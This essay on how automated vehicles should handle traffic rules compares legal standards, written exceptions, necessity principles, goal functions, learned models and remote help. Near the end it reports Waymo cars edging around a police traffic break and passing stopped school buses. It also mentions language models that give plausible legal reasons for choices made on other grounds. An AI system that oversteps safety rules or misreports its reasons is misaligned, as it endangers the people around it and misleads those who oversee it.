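Disagreement about right and wrong matters most in hard cases. In one that Goodall adapts from Gary Marcus, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which ends in a severe crash unless the bus returns to its lane. Goodall suggests multiplying the severity of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. With invented severities of 40 for the head-on crash and 80 for a failed squeeze, the car should squeeze past only if the chance of failure is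 below 50%. People will disagree about those severities and about whether the number of passengers on the bus matters. But nearly everyone would drive around the fallen branch, so a rule that makes the car wait there fails in an easy case.

Designers can make any list of rules trivially complete by adding a default. Goodall proposes that the vehicle should "brake and evade" when the rules don't cover a situation, conflict, or leave the right action uncertain. This default suits the bridge case but doesn't help the car behind the van, because that car has already braked and has nothing to evade.

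### Whether human traffic law has the same gaps

Traffic law does not cover every situation either, but people can still drive under it, partly because it includes vague standards. British law defines careless driving as driving that falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. The American Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to use "due care" to avoid hitting pedestrians, regardless of its other provisions.

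Such terms leave part of the decision to the driver and, in a dispute, to a court. D'Amato and colleagues cite *Leming v. Texas* (2016), which concerned a law requiring drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practical". The state's highest criminal court explained that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. A Florida court was less flexible, holding that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was reason enough for the police to stop a driver.

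Human drivers fill gaps in traffic law as they drive, so Goodall's argument counts against the law only when it is applied literally. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall grants that enough laws, written in terms a computer could apply, would solve the problem, but says current law falls far short of that.

Engineers can turn a vague standard into a number. German drivers use a rule of thumb that the safe following distance in metres is half the speed in km/h, which gives 50 m at 100 km/h. Manas and colleagues describe other work that derives its thresholds from hundreds of recorded human lane changes. But with a fixed number, the vehicle again applies the rule literally, keeping the same 50 m in rain as in sunshine. Court rulings help only a little, because they apply in one state and few traffic offences reach an appeal.

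Manufacturers also have less room for error than human drivers do. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, point out that most small lapses by human drivers go unseen, and that the police often give only a warning for those they notice. An automated vehicle records every breach, so a manufacturer that expects prosecutors to read the records has a reason to choose the strictest interpretation of every rule, even where a court might have been lenient.

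### Exceptions written in advance

The most direct remedy for a rule that misfires is an exception. Manas and Paschke, whose framework the survey by Manas and colleagues covers, arrange traffic rules as base rules with layers of exceptions above them. The base rule might be "do not cross a solid line", with an exception for passing a stalled vehicle cautiously. In logical notation, the two together say that at every moment

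cross → (stalled ∧ clear)

or in words, the car crosses the line only if there is a stalled vehicle ahead and the oncoming lane is clear. This would release the car behind the broken-down van.

It would also let the car pass a school bus that has stopped to let children off, if the software counted the bus as stalled. American drivers generally have to stop for such a bus while its red lights flash. So the designers add a second layer, where "bus" means a school bus with its lights flashing:

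cross → (stalled ∧ clear ∧ ¬bus)

A police officer may then wave traffic past a bus that has broken down with its lights on, which calls for a third layer.

Exceptions can also conflict with each other. Suppose one requires the car to clear the way for an ambulance, and another forbids it to pass a school bus with flashing lights. If the car is behind the bus and the ambulance is behind the car, the car cannot obey both. The designers then have to rank the exceptions, for instance in a rulebook, and the ranking may need exceptions of its own. Twenty exceptions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, any of which might contain an unnoticed conflict. Software can search for these conflicts, but Manas and colleagues warn that the combinations soon become too numerous to check except within narrow limits.

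Each condition also depends on what the car can detect. A van whose driver is delivering a parcel looks much like one that has broken down, and both may have their hazard lights on. A definition based on time, such as "stationary for 30 seconds", would also cover cars queuing at a red light.

One advantage of written exceptions is that engineers and courts can inspect them. A car that crosses a solid line can log which exception it relied on, so an investigator can tell whether the breach was justified. The evidence that the method works still covers only parts of the traffic code, such as motorway driving or simple junctions. Nobody has yet shown that a full set of exceptions would stay manageable, and even a full set would not cover situations that the designers failed to imagine.

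### A duty of care

A general principle can apply to situations that nobody listed. D'Amato and colleagues, a group from Ford working with Gerdes, take theirs from the way American courts treat drivers who break traffic law in an emergency. A driver may plead necessity, which means admitting the offence but arguing that there was no reasonable way to avoid a greater harm. Under their principles, an automated vehicle may set aside a specific traffic rule only if

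- this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision,
- no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision,
- obeying the rule would probably cause greater harm, and
- breaking it does not breach the duty of care that the vehicle owes to anyone else.

The duty of care is defined for the planner as a minimum distance that depends on speed, road surface and the reasonable actions of others. The planner first sacrifices the passengers' comfort, then its distance from whoever or whatever is causing the danger, and only then compliance with the traffic code. It never deliberately gives up its distance from a third party. A path that breaks the code must end either lawfully or in a safe stop. Otherwise, a planner that plans about 10 seconds ahead could avoid one collision by taking a path that leads to another just beyond that time.

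One example is a pedestrian who steps into the road too close to the car for it to stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if swerving might have done less total harm.

The necessity principle does not help the car 40 m from the van, because that car can stop. But D'Amato and colleagues have a separate principle for vague laws, under which the car should choose manoeuvres that help it or other traffic keep moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable. In their example, which is close to the van case, a state forbids drivers to enter the oncoming lane except to avoid an obstruction. Designers may count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and let the car go around it when that is reasonably safe.

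This lets their scheme take progress into account, but only where the law's wording allows it. If a state's law contains an explicit ban with no exception, the car has to wait, and the developer should take the matter up with regulators. Identical cars behind identical vans could therefore behave differently in neighboring states. D'Amato and colleagues accept this loss of mobility because it lets lawmakers control how the cars behave by changing the law.

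An ambulance stuck behind the car at a red light is a harder case for the principles. Moving slowly into an empty junction might save a patient's life, but no collision is imminent and the rule about red lights is explicit, so the principles seem to keep the car where it is. The legal defence they are based on is broader, and one of the cases quoted, *People v. Morris*, involved reckless driving on the way to a hospital. The principles narrow "harm" to collisions, which a planner can predict, and so leave out harm to the patient.

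D'Amato and colleagues support their principles with court decisions and worked diagrams, not tests of a planner. Gerdes told Stanford HAI in 2023 that Ford was using the work to write requirements for automated vehicles. That suggests engineers can apply the principles, but it doesn't show how well a car would perform under them.

### Breaking rules for safety

Reed and colleagues would go further and let a vehicle break a traffic rule whenever breaking it lowers the overall risk. They examine two rules, the speed limit and the ban on mounting the kerb, using responses to a consultation by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The consultation drew 178 respondents, including carmakers, police forces and charities.

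Respondents disagreed even about these two simple rules. Some would never let an automated vehicle exceed the speed limit, and feared that any tolerance would become the real limit. Others would allow it for 5 or 10 seconds to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived. A majority would let a vehicle mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would allow this so that an emergency vehicle could pass at low speed, but only about a third would allow it to keep traffic flowing.

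Reed and colleagues conclude that no list of permitted breaches could cover every situation. They propose an "ethical goal function" instead, a formula that gives each possible behaviour a value, so that the vehicle can choose the highest. Legislators would set it after public debate, test it in simulation and revise it as they saw how vehicles behaved. Manufacturers could still give their cars different driving styles, but owners could not alter the function. (Other researchers have suggested an "ethical knob" that lets owners decide how strongly the car favours its passengers. Reed and colleagues reject it, since a selfish setting could kill a pedestrian.)

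The consultation supports one part of this proposal, that somebody with public authority has to settle the disagreement. It does not show that a goal function would work, and Reed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet supplied one. Goodall's argument also still partly applies to a formula, which always returns an answer but can weigh only the factors its designers thought to include. If they left out the patient in the ambulance, the car stays at the red light, as it would under an incomplete list of rules.

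Another worry is that rule-breaking makes cars harder to predict. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Goodall found that other vehicles struck automated ones from behind 4.8 times as often as they struck human-driven ones. Goodall suspected that part of the reason was where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions. A car's predictability depends on what people expect, which does not always match traffic law. The car may surprise them by running a red light for an ambulance, but also by obeying a rule when every driver around it expects otherwise.

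### Judgement learned from examples

A designer who cannot state a rule may still be able to show examples of it. Goodall compares this to machine translation, where systems that learned from texts overtook systems with rules written by experts. ALVINN, an early self-driving system at Carnegie Mellon, learned to steer from two minutes of human driving. For moral decisions, Goodall suggests training a neural network on simulations and recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People would score the possible responses without time pressure, and written rules would limit what the network could do. Waymo's design is broadly similar, with a separate layer that checks the paths a learned model produces.

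The examples are hard to collect. In a "flying pass", a driver approaches a stationary queue at high speed and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Researchers at Virginia Tech who had fitted cars with sensors found that the readings from these passes often looked just like those from a near-crash, so they had to check video of the driver's face for signs of alarm.

A network may also learn what people do instead of what they think is right. Goodall's example is a driver who pushes another car into oncoming traffic to escape a collision. Because it is hard to tell why a network produces a given decision, a manufacturer could also hide in it a strong preference for the car's own passengers.

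Reed and colleagues doubt that any training set can cover the rare situations in which collisions happen. They add that a system trained only on examples does not learn why a behaviour is right, so it has no principle to apply to a new situation and cannot justify its actions afterwards.

Models that reason in language are meant to address these last two objections. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and others that looks up the traffic laws relevant to a scene, uses a language model to interpret them, and passes the advice to the planner with an explanation. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the law and the model infers that the car should stop. A language model can also work with a term like "due care" without first converting it to a number.

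Language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach different conclusions about similar cases. Manas and colleagues call these errors unacceptable in a car. They describe the system as experimental and give no error rate. The system's explanation may also make the car look more reliable than it is, because a model can give a sound legal reason for a manoeuvre it chose on some other basis. As a safer option, Manas and colleagues mention software that translates rules written in restricted English into logic. Its output is predictable, but a legal expert has to foresee the need for each rule and write it down.

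Most of the survey's measured results on scarce data concern recognition. In one, adding logical constraints to a vision system raised its detection score by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the training images had labels. This suggests that rules can partly make up for missing examples, but it is little help in deciding what a car should do once it has recognised the scene correctly.

Rare situations are hard to test for the same reason they are hard to learn. If a situation comes up once every million kilometres, a car would have to drive about 300 million km without mishandling it to show, by the 3/n rule of thumb used earlier, that it mishandles it less than 1% of the time. Simulation can supply the encounters much faster, but mostly for situations that somebody thought to simulate.

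### Help from people

A person may be able to assess a situation that the car cannot. Somebody at the roadside can direct the car by gesture or speech, or a remote adviser can look through its cameras and suggest what to do. D'Amato and colleagues explicitly allow remote advice when a rule needs interpretation.

The car behind the van is a good candidate for remote advice. It has already stopped, the question is simple, and an adviser may notice that the van's driver has opened the bonnet. The adviser can tell the car to go around, and the car can check the oncoming lane itself. Remote advice would come too late for a pedestrian who steps out 8 m ahead. Goodall cites American highway guidance that allows a driver travelling at 100 km/h 200 to 400 m, or 7 to 14 seconds, to take in an unusual situation and respond. A remote adviser, who starts with less knowledge of the scene, is unlikely to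 be quicker.

The car also has to detect when it needs help. Some respondents to the Law Commission thought that a human should take over whenever a vehicle had to mount the kerb. Reed and colleagues reply that the vehicle would then have to recognise those moments promptly and hand over control safely. A car that has misinterpreted the scene may not request help at all.

People at the roadside often know the most about what is happening, but their signals are easy to misread. Even under controlled conditions, the gesture-recognition system mentioned earlier got about one signal in 33 wrong. With speech, the vehicle must also work out whether the speaker has authority. "Go on, move" might come from a police officer, a builder or an impatient driver, and only the officer can normally overrule a red light.

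### How philosophers judge everyday driving

All of these methods require some idea of what people would find acceptable. The agent-deed-consequence model breaks this judgement into three parts: the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver obeys the rules, and the outcome. *Morality on the road* (2025) was the first study to test the model on traffic. It surveyed people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, recruited through an international mailing list and North American philosophy departments. The researchers excluded 32 of the 306 people who finished the survey because they gave the same answer throughout, which left 274.

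Each participant read two short stories about ordinary drives. In one, a parent who is late for the school run comes to an amber light. Depending on the version, the parent is caring or abusive, the parent stops or accelerates, and the child arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. The other story follows the same pattern with a cat on its way to the vet. Participants rated the driver's action from 1 ("not at all acceptable") to 10.

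Obeying the rule raised the rating by 2.7 points on average, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.1. These effects did not quite add up, because obeying the rule raised a good driver's rating more than a bad driver's. If they had, a driver who obeyed the rule and arrived late would have scored about 1.6 points higher than one who broke it and arrived on time.

The researchers also expected deontologists to give more weight to rules and utilitarians to give more weight to outcomes, but they found no such difference. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a standard that people of different moral views can accept. However, the questionnaire classed only 37 participants as deontologists, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The model also fitted the story about the cat poorly, and most of its support comes from the story about the amber light.

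The survey did not ask about rules that work badly in unforeseen situations, so it cannot show whether the same philosophers would object to a car crossing a line to pass a broken-down van. The study seems to favour waiting behind the van, since waiting is obedient and merely slow. But stopping at an amber light is sensible, and the driver who accelerates gains only punctuality. The drivers in the study were also human, whereas a car has no character to judge, although people may judge its manufacturer's motives instead.

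### A police traffic break

A car that is ready to go around obstacles will sometimes go around one that is there for a reason. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco while others cleared debris from the freeway, a routine measure called a traffic break. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes what a passenger in the front row of stopped cars filmed. A driverless Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo returned to the queue.

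The Highway Patrol confirmed that several officers had used their cars to block the Waymo, a crude but effective form of human guidance. It said it had not been in contact with the company before or afterwards.

The official statement describes the officers' actions but not what the software computed. The car may have taken the patrol cars for ordinary stopped vehicles, in which case an exception for passing obstructions would have led it to look for a gap. It may have recognised them as police cars without understanding that they were closing the road. Or it may have detected the closure and given it too little weight. Its hesitation is consistent with all three explanations. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, writes that the car could not recognise the blockade, which is plausible but unproven.

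Barmann also blames the incident for California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving. But according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), Waymo linked the ban to construction zones on Highway 101, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* gives the same reason. The traffic break may have added to the state's concern, but it has not been established as the cause.

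### Stopped school buses

On the same day as the traffic break, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo had fixed an older problem in which its vehicles passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 and told the agency that it had finished updating the software on 17 November that year. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, RQ26006, in which NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and places most of those it had identified after that date. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

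St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March 2026. Its recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make the cars pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". This narrows the possible causes a little, because a car that slows has probably detected the bus, though perhaps only as a large vehicle in its way. It might then have stopped detecting the stop arm, wrongly registered the lights as off, or classed the bus as an obstruction and gone around it. In the last case, the same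 flexibility that lets a car get around a stopped van would have let it drive past a place where children cross. None of this shows that the planner explicitly weighed the children's safety against a delay. NHTSA intends to determine the causes.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. For example, if Waymo's cars had 10 incidents in 50 million km before the update and 15 in 150 million km afterwards, the rate would have halved. NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot work out whether the rate rose or fell.
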